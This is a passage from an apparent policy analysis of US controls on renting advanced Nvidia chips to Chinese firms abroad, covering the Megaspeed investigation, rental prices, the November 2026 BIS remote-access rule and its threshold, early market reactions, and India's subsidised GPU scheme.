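US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China, which was illegal without a licence. Megaspeed also had large contracts with a unit of Alibaba, but renting chips to Alibaba outside China was legal, so the contracts do not prove that Megaspeed diverted any.

Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The records include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more, both involving Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6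 billion deals*, the records do not identify the end users of the computing power, or show that anyone in China used it remotely or that any hardware went there.

The two Apex contracts work out at about $3.45 million per system. The 72-chip systems planned for Aolani cost about $5 million each, so if Megaspeed's were similar, Apex was paying around 70% of their price in advance, which is close to financing the purchase. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* also cites records showing that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations.

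If the pledge covered restricted chips, a default could have given Alibaba a claim to hardware it needed a licence to buy. By contrast, Aolani says its customers do not own its chips or have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to gain from the allegation.

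The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. By 16 November 2026, US authorities had not disclosed any charges.

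Singaporean authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country. Both could be right if the servers never reached Malaysia.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, the company said on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips. Comparing a full count with Nvidia's sales records would show whether any chips were missing, but not who had used the rest. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November over the risk of diversion, and Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex.

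Even apart from Megaspeed, smuggling and overseas data centres are hard to separate. The Decoder mentions a report that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trained models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips that had come from data centres in Southeast Asia. An operator can therefore rent out its machines lawfully at first and sell them later.

### What tenants paid

Renting abroad could be cheap because operators ran little legal risk and so had little reason to charge extra for it. Datasection's prices look close to the ordinary cost. Its Osaka servers cost $272 million, or about $2.07 per GPU-hour over the three-year contract. The remaining $1.02 of the hourly price has to cover the building, electricity, staff, financing and profit, although Datasection can keep using the servers after the contract ends.

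In April 2026, B300s in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. The Standard does not specify whether this was per chip or per server, but it was almost certainly for a whole server. If it were for one chip, the owner of an eight-chip server would earn back its 7 million yuan price in less than five months. Divided across eight chips and the 730 hours in a month, the maximum rent is about 33 yuan, or $4.70, per GPU-hour.

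The April rent was 55% higher than the $3.04 in Datasection's Sydney contract for the same chip, the B300, but that contract dates from 2025 and rents rose afterwards. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year rental of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rose from about $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.80 in August 2026. If the rise was steady, it had reached nearly 40% by April. The same increase would put the foreign price of a B300 at about $4.20 and the Chinese premium at 11%. A one-year tenant would also normally pay more per hour than one who took 10,000 chips for three years. So the premium for renting was probably well below the 82% premium for buying. In 2024, the older A100 rented for less in China than in the United States.

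The option of renting abroad may have capped what companies would pay to rent chips in China. A company that can rent a B300 in Malaysia for $4 an hour has little reason to pay $8 in Shanghai, so the owner of a smuggled server could not charge enough to make up for the server's high price. Datasection's contract covered the cost of its first Sydney servers in just under two years, while the owner of a smuggled server would need about three years at the April rent.

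Owners may instead have accepted the low rent because they expected their servers to rise in value. A server that cost $1 million in April could have sold for $2.8 million in October, a gain more than ten times the roughly $165,000 it could have earned in rent over those six months. The Standard doesn't report where the rented machines were. If they were abroad, their rent cannot show that foreign competition held down rents in China.

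If there was a cap, it did not protect everyone. By October some buyers in China were paying 4.7 times the international price for a server, and operators abroad were asking Chinese tenants for tougher terms. Tom's Hardware reports a proposal that the AI developer Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because operators and their lenders feared a ban on such rentals.

Renting abroad was still the better deal for anyone who could do it. Even at 50% above the American rental rate, $2.8 million would have rented eight B300s for 3.7 years. Buyers who paid that price for a server may have been unable to find capacity abroad, or may have had data that could not leave China.

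### Nvidia's 51% demand

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia introduced the demand that summer and applied it worldwide, but only to new contracts, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Its sales and regional teams passed the demand on verbally. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

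The demand limits the Chinese share of a cloud company's business, but not the total computing power it can rent to Chinese firms. A company with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, and one with a million could rent 490,000. The condition on H200 exports that ties shipments to China to sales in the United States is similar. Oracle, which has many other customers, might be barely affected. A small operator that relies on one Chinese customer would have to find non-Chinese customers before it could expand. A Singapore-based cloud company complained that there were too few of them outside the United States.

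Nscale shows how an operator might comply while keeping its Chinese tenant. ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73% of its revenue in 2025, but Nscale has since signed contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and the American AI developer Anthropic. Its Chinese business can also grow as long as the rest of its business grows fast enough. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a report of further leases.

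Nvidia would also have to establish which tenants are Chinese. Datasection's direct contract is with NowNaw, a Tokyo company, and Nscale's is with a Singaporean company. An operator that classified customers by the country on the contract could report no Chinese customers.

### Does renting weaken the controls?

Mike Lawler, the American congressman behind a bill to regulate remote access, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has given a similar warning, according to Tan. They argue that it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over the internet. Autonomous weapons and some battlefield systems need the hardware on site, but training an advanced model or analysing intelligence does not.

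Tan notes one counterargument that individual tenants were too small to matter much. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. The reported leases of 36,000 and 100,000 chips make this counterargument much weaker. In terms of price, the hardware ban was also a small obstacle to a company like Tencent, which could apparently rent B200s at close to the ordinary cost.

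Others see an advantage in having Chinese companies depend on chips outside China, because the United States may be able to watch what they do and cut them off later. It could not cut off servers smuggled into China in the same way. The threat is believable because Datasection can cancel its contracts if US rules tighten. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said that at worst the company might have to stop operating for about a week while it replaced the customer.

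Cutting off a company's access only stops future use, because the company can copy any model it has already trained to China and keep it. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese companies could send their data abroad for training and bring the model back. His company's business gives him an interest in the growth of overseas data centres, but the existing rules did not stop companies from doing so.

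It is less clear how closely anyone can monitor what customers run. Cloud companies technically can, but generally say they don't. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, which would help with a customer of Oracle but much less with one of Aolani. Tan thinks this is probably part of the reason Chinese firms prefer data centres outside the United States.

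Tenants can also hide who they are. Alibaba reached Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean company whose owner was in the Cayman Islands, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. BIS's enforcement arm didn't start listing the countries where Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips until August 2026, which suggests it had not been watching the market closely. It began the review after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American ones on benchmarks. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through Thailand, so the model's success can't be credited to lawful rentals alone.

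Tan also describes an argument for waiting. The United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once, and using it early could speed up China's work on its own chips or provoke China to restrict rare earth exports again. But the threat loses value as Chinese chips improve.

Nvidia argues that restrictions would send customers to foreign suppliers. It says that if the world's clouds run on foreign chips, foreign companies will also build the models and applications for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia profits from selling chips to cloud providers that rent to Chinese firms, but its reported 51% demand would turn some of those firms away. It may have hoped that a limited restriction would prevent a stricter law.

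Chinese chipmakers could not have supplied replacements for the rented chips in 2026 because they could not meet demand in China. Replacement is a greater risk in the longer term. If checking tenants becomes expensive, operators in Southeast Asia may switch to Chinese chips once there are enough to buy, and the United States would then be unable to control who rents them.

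## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. BIS then restricted the larger rentals with a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which it released on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an "interim final rule", it applies while BIS considers the comments.

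BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to release it. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, this wording points to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

### Which sales need a licence

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to whoever supplies the chips, not to the Chinese tenant. A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

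A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran. The parent's location matters because Chinese firms often rent compute through foreign subsidiaries. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, for example, counts as Chinese.

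The rule also covers chips that an operator already has. Otherwise, an operator could buy chips for European customers and rent them to a Chinese one a month later. According to another law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2026), BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. The rule doesn't exempt American companies' foreign data centres, so Oracle would need permission for a lease like the one it reportedly signed with Tencent in Southeast Asia.

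BIS will decide applications case by case, as it does for H200 exports to China. The rule is therefore not a formal ban, but it could become one in practice if BIS refuses most applications.

### How much hardware that is

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). An article on the rule in the National Law Review (2026) gives approximate figures for other chips.

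| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.6 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3.1 | 4 |

The threshold is far below the size of the leases Chinese firms had reportedly signed. ByteDance's B200s in Norway, about 2,000 of them, total 72 million TPP, or six times the threshold, and the 36,000 planned for Malaysia would be 108 times.

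The new threshold is also lower than the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which the new rule formally abolishes. According to BIS, that plan would have let exporters send a buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an ordinary licence. The new threshold is 45% of that, but it applies to the computing power that all of a data centre's covered customers can use, whereas the old limit applied to a year's shipments to one buyer.

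TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long somebody uses them. A company that rented 222 B300s all year would use 1.9 million GPU-hours and stay below the threshold, while one that rented 1,000 for a week would exceed it with 168,000 GPU-hours. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop companies from training large models, which takes many connected chips at once. It also allows sizeable rentals below the threshold, since 222 B300s would cost about $14 million a year at late-November American rates.

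An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres". These are data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as if they were one facility, even if the only link between them is digital.

A Chinese company could still try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. It would need 109 of them to match the 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. It would also struggle to train one model across so many sites, and if it connected them to do so, BIS might count them as linked. Inference is easier to spread out, since each copy of a finished model can run separately.

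### From checking customers to checking the customers' customers

The idea of making cloud companies identify their customers is older than the rule. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies providing large amounts of computing power carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, modelled on those used by banks. They argued that controlling access through the cloud could be more precise than banning chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

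In January 2024, BIS proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished that rule when Trump took office a year later and revoked one of the orders behind it.

The November rule places the duty on the chip supplier instead. To show that it did not know about a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

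If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, suppliers would be better off not asking for the information.

Suppose a supplier sells 500 B300s to a Japanese operator, which rents 300 of them to a company in Tokyo. The 300 chips come to 16.2 million TPP. If the Tokyo company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence. If the operator won't reveal who owns the tenant, the supplier has to assume it needs one. If the tenant is Japanese but uses the chips to train a model for a Shenzhen company, the sale also needs a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

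Ownership records would show the operator the Shenzhen parent, but to find the Shenzhen customer it would have to know what its tenant does with the chips and who receives the results. India's fingerprint machines had a similar weakness, because they identified the person collecting grain but did not show how much she received. The rule prohibits more than KYC checks can detect, so enforcement will depend largely on how far suppliers investigate tenants whose ownership looks harmless.

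Suppliers must also warn buyers who receive chips without a licence that later renting them to covered companies above the threshold would require a licence. The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim that it did not know the rules.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

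### Recommendation systems and risky countries

A data centre may serve covered companies without a licence if they use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content to users, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance, which built its business on recommending videos, and the online retailer Alibaba are obvious candidates for this exemption. It does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

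The exemption could be difficult to police. A customer can switch a B300 from ranking videos to training a language model without anyone moving the chip or changing the name on the contract. The operator would have to monitor what the customer runs to notice the switch. A customer also has a reason to exaggerate how much capacity its recommendations need.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale mention only the other five countries.

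Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need these country licences, as long as their suppliers report each transaction to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. BIS therefore has a record of how many chips each company should have, but someone still has to check it by counting the chips in the data centre. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use could help show whether the declared chips are running.

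The US government has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Without such threats, a government that earns tax revenue from data centres may have little reason to enforce another country's rules.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a supplier that delivers chips to Texas has not exported them. A Chinese company could therefore lose access to 1,000 B300s in Malaysia and rent the same number in Texas. That weakens the argument that the computing power itself is too dangerous for these companies to use.

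### Did a 2023 rule already ban the rentals?

BIS also claims that many of the rentals were illegal before November 2026. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023 and required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most of the industry took this to mean that a Chinese company could not receive the chips, even at a foreign subsidiary. BIS now says the phrase always included exports to a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

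The 2023 test depends on the share of a data centre rented to Chinese companies, while the new test depends on the amount. An operator with 10,000 B200s that rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese company stays within the 50% limit but reaches 12 times the new threshold. An operator with 300 that rents 200 to a Chinese company is below the new threshold but over the 50% limit. Nvidia's 51% requirement for its cloud customers fits the 2023 test, as BIS now interprets it, but would not be enough to satisfy the new one.

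BIS's record makes its interpretation hard to accept. In January 2009 it advised that US export regulations did not apply to providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer no goods, software or technology. In 2023 BIS also asked for comments on whether to restrict rentals, which it would have had little reason to do if it had just banned them.

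BIS has a reasonable reply, at least for the largest contracts. The 2009 advice concerned the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns shipments of hardware. If an operator buys 5,000 chips only because a Chinese company has agreed to use all of them, it is natural to say the operator bought them for that company. The argument is weaker for an operator that bought chips first and found Chinese tenants later.

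BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May, but it does not settle the matter. BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. But it also told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips, provided they were otherwise following the regulations. An operator with a Chinese tenant could easily have taken this as permission to continue.

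Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". Even if BIS never wins a case over them, the claims may frighten operators and their lenders, because a contract they thought legal in 2025 could now lead to an investigation.

### Did BIS need a new law?

BIS may not have the authority to issue the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports and later transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this authority clearly covers a foreign company renting out computing power.

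BIS's legal case seems strongest for new shipments, because it has long required licences for goods that normally don't need one if the exporter knows of a prohibited use. It also has a decent argument about changes of use, since the regulations treat a new end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. Its case is weakest against an operator that already had a Chinese tenant on 19 November and keeps it. The chips haven't moved and their use hasn't changed, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would violate without a licence.

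Congress has considered removing the doubt. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would stop foreign entities from using controlled items through a cloud network without a BIS licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

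BIS's opponents can cite its support for the bill as evidence that the agency thought it lacked the power, but an agency may also want a law that confirms a power it believes it has. Still, a court choosing between the 2009 advice and the new interpretation would probably want to know why BIS had supported the bill.

BIS may be able to get most of what it wants without winning in court. Operators need new chips every few years, and nearly all the best ones come from American companies. If keeping one Chinese tenant could cut an operator off from those chips, it has a strong reason to comply even if it thinks the rule is unlawful. Operators that don't plan to expand, or that were set up for a single Chinese customer, have less to lose.

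### The first three weeks

Data centres across Asia had bought chips to rent to Chinese companies and now needed other customers. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks rental prices, said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) that operators were trying to sell their excess capacity to American buyers. Market participants seemed to assume that Chinese firms would lose all cloud access to Nvidia chips, although the rule allows small rentals and licensed ones.

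Some owners tried to sell the chips themselves. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, linked an increase in listings directly to the rule, and that sales of thousands of B300s were under discussion. An analyst at Goldman Sachs also noticed an unusually large number of previously installed chips for sale.

At the same time, new supply to the region slowed. Freedom Bunker reports that ten days after the rule appeared, Nvidia told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that financing for data centres with Chinese links began to freeze. Lenders have reason to be cautious, because a data centre built for one Chinese tenant may have no income after February.

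Liquid Compute's index of the B300's rental price fell from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. But the price was already falling in October, before the rule, and on 24 November it was still 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Another measure for the B300, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), also fell, though it is about 50% higher than the index.

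| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 rent, Liquid Compute index | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) | −7% | The Business Times |
| B300 implied rent | about $11.50 (21 November) | $10.85 (28 November) | −5.7% | EconoTimes |
| B200 implied rent | about $9.10 (21 November) | $9.52 (28 November) | +4.7% | EconoTimes |
| B300 rent in China | mid-November | early December | nearly +10% | One reseller, in Freedom Bunker |
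| B300 server price in China | $2.8m (October) | $3m (early December) | +7% | Tom's Hardware; Freedom Bunker |

The B200's rent rose, though it should have fallen if operators had dumped all kinds of chips on the market. The surplus may consist mainly of B300s, or the weekly figures may be noisy. The two indices differ by half on the price of the same chip, so they are weak evidence about a 5% change in a week.

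In China, server prices rose mostly before the rule and changed little afterwards. The rule is more likely to affect rents, because a company that loses rented chips in Malaysia will probably look for others to rent before it spends $3 million on a server. The Chinese resellers reported that more clients were leasing instead of buying. With B300s out of stock, one reseller was offering the H200, the H100 and the A100, a chip from 2020.

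The Chinese government objected the day after the release. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of violating understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. He said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests.

The rule's effect is hard to isolate because several other events happened in the same weeks, each of which could have made suppliers and lenders more cautious about Chinese customers. Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the rule, in a scandal over his relationship with a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal had prompted the rule. The government blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November.

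### Why a wider price gap works in both directions

Legal rentals abroad had probably limited the gap between compute rents inside and outside China. The rule restricts these rentals, which separates the two markets.

Suppose a B300 rented for $100 a day both inside and outside China before the rule. If rents fall by 7% outside China and rise by 10% inside, the chip rents for $93 outside and $110 inside, a premium of 18%. A Chinese developer's budget then buys 15% less computing power than it would elsewhere. The controls have become more effective, as measured by what excluded users must pay.

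But the premium is also what an operator can earn by breaking the rule. Take one that has 1,000 B300s and can rent them to an American customer for $7.19 an hour. If a Chinese company secretly offers 10% more, the operator gains about $6.3 million a year by accepting. If it offers 30% more, the gain is $18.9 million. Hiding the tenant behind another company costs very little compared with moving a server. An operator that would lose $100 million if caught should accept the first offer only if it puts the chance of getting caught in a year below about 6%, and the second if it puts the chance below 19%. (The offers and the loss are invented.)

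Smuggling servers has also become more tempting. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenant can sell its B300s in a market with many other sellers, or to a buyer who will pay several times as much and ask for no paperwork. Nvidia uses a list of approved buyers to control who gets new servers, but it has much less control over second-hand ones. Surplus B300s could therefore become a new source for smugglers just as country licences and monthly reports make new servers harder to obtain.

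Three weeks is too short a time to show whether separation or diversion will prevail. Existing operators have until 17 February to get a licence, so some Chinese companies may still be using the same chips as before. Setting up a shell company, finding a lender and moving servers can take months. Exchange controls also tended to work best before traders found ways around them.

If American and other permitted customers take the surplus B300s while Chinese rents stay high, the two markets are probably staying separate. If the surplus disappears without a matching increase in capacity elsewhere and Chinese rents fall, Chinese users have probably gained access to some of the chips. Rents alone could mislead, because they would also fall if Chinese chipmakers began to meet more of the demand, or if BIS approved many of the licences.

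## India's subsidised GPU programme

India's government pays part of the rent on GPUs for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. It wants more people to use the chips, whereas the American controls are meant to keep them from certain companies. The subsidy scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about ₹104 billion. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* puts the compute budget at ₹45.6 billion.

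Private cloud companies buy the chips and the government only discounts their use, according to The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. Unlike ration grain, the chips never belong to the state.

### How bidding sets the price

In August 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited cloud companies to offer chips for rent. Nineteen applied and ten passed a technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Each quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply. The lowest bid for each type became the official price, and other companies could supply that type if they matched it. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) adds that companies can join every quarter, at the existing rates or lower ones.

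The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, made the lowest bid, ₹170 an hour, for a single H100 SXM, the version of Nvidia's H100 built for AI servers. With the full subsidy, the user pays ₹102 and the government pays ₹68, so E2E still receives its full price. But the bidding may force it to charge less than it could elsewhere.

MeitY published a market price beside each bid. The dollar figures below assume 86 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate in January 2025.

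| One H100 SXM, January 2025 | On demand, per hour | One-year rental, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Published market price | ₹480 ($5.58) | ₹352.50 ($4.10) |
| Lowest bid | ₹170 ($1.98) | ₹130 ($1.51) |
| User's price after a 40% subsidy | ₹102 ($1.19) | ₹78 ($0.91) |

On these figures, an excluded user would pay 4.7 times as much as a subsidised user for an hour on demand. But the market prices are doubtful. The ministry lists a set of eight H100s at ₹11,208 an hour, or ₹1,401 per chip, which is nearly three times the price of renting one chip alone. The market prices also appear to be list prices, and large customers usually pay less.

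### From ₹115 to ₹65

The minister told parliament in February 2025 that the average rate was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). A 40% reduction brings that to about ₹70. When the government opened its portal a month later, the minister promised prices "as low as Rs 67/hour", according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*.

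*India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), from the government's news service, the Press Information Bureau, shows that a second round of bidding in May 2025 lowered the H100 SXM rate by 10%, to ₹153, and several other rates by about as much. By February 2026 the official price was ₹65, according to the bureau. Lower bids could explain that price, since an average bid of ₹108 would come to about ₹65 after a 40% subsidy. However, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average bid after three rounds at nearly ₹115, so the ₹65 price must reflect a different mix of chips or a subsidy slightly above 40%.

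These averages include weak chips such as Nvidia's L4, for which the lowest bid was ₹50 in January 2025, so none of them is what a model developer pays. A subsidised user pays about ₹92 for an H100 priced at ₹153.

### What an applicant has to prove

Applicants log in with a government digital identity and upload documents for an official to check. According to IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?*, a researcher can qualify with 150 citations, or with an h-index of 5, which means five papers with at least five citations each. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. These conditions would exclude most shell companies like those that bought Venezuela's cheap dollars.

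The user then submits a project proposal and a draft bill. The portal of IndiaAI, the agency that runs the scheme, automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight H100s for 26 days. A committee reviews larger requests. Users must submit these by the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next, so the wait is roughly two to six weeks. An approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

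IndiaAI also says it conducts regular audits and accepts connections only from listed IP addresses. The address list makes it harder for an outsider to use a shared login, but it doesn't stop an approved user from running an outsider's job and sending back the results.

### Sarvam's 4,096 chips

The largest allocation up to mid-2025 went to Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. It received 4,096 H100s from the cloud company Yotta, at a cost of ₹2.47 billion. Sarvam had them for six months, according to The Indian Express' *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*. That works out to about 17.9 million GPU-hours at about ₹137.50 each, close to the lowest six-month bid of ₹139.

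It is less clear how much of this the government paid. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* relayed a report that builders of foundation models get compute free, while other users get 40% off. Hindustan Times' *Access to GPUs is a national concern* described Sarvam's chips as fully subsidised, citing the portal. But Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* put the subsidy at ₹987 million, which is 40% of the cost. In November 2026, Sarvam's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, also spoke of a 40% discount.

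The published totals for mid-2025 disagree in the same way. Hindustan Times put all subsidies at ₹2.6 billion and Outlook Business at ₹1.12 billion. If the larger total includes 100% of Sarvam's cost and the smaller one 40%, subtracting Sarvam's share from either leaves ₹132 million for everyone else. Both totals therefore seem to come from one list of allocations that treated Sarvam differently at different times. In that case, the ₹1.12 billion that Outlook Business describes as disbursed would have been promised but not necessarily paid. The government's call for proposals allowed it to buy shares in the start-ups, so it may have covered Sarvam's other 60% that way, though neither outlet mentions such a deal.

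IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the subsidies allocated by May 2026 at ₹13.3 billion. Three months later, ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. These two figures can't cover the same projects, because ₹13.3 billion spread over 9.3 million hours would be more than ₹1,400 an hour, about nine times the official price of an H100. Sarvam's run alone nominally used nearly twice that many hours, so the 9.3 million figure probably excludes the builders of foundation models. The ₹13.3 billion is about five times the larger of the mid-2025 totals, so another developer may since have received more than Sarvam.

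### No reported resale

There appear to be no public reports, up to late November 2026, of a user reselling IndiaAI hours, and no published audit that found any. This is weak evidence that resale is rare. The buyer and the seller would both be satisfied, the chips would stay where they were, and the cloud company would still get paid. Suppose that serious diversion had a one-in-five chance of reaching the newspapers by now. Someone who began by thinking it as likely as not should then lower their estimate only from 50% to 44%. (The one-in-five is invented.)

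Showing that computing time isn't being diverted would require someone to look for diversion, as economists did for India's grain with household surveys. An auditor could pick projects at random, compare the provider's logs with the approved proposals, and publish the share of hours that didn't match. If IndiaAI's audits do this, the results don't seem to be public.

The one dispute over misuse concerned Sarvam. In November 2026 it launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to AI models, including Chinese ones. Critics objected because the government had backed Sarvam to reduce India's dependence on foreign technology. Kumar replied that Token Factory ran on chips Sarvam had obtained privately, and that the government had paid its subsidy to cloud providers, not to Sarvam, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*.

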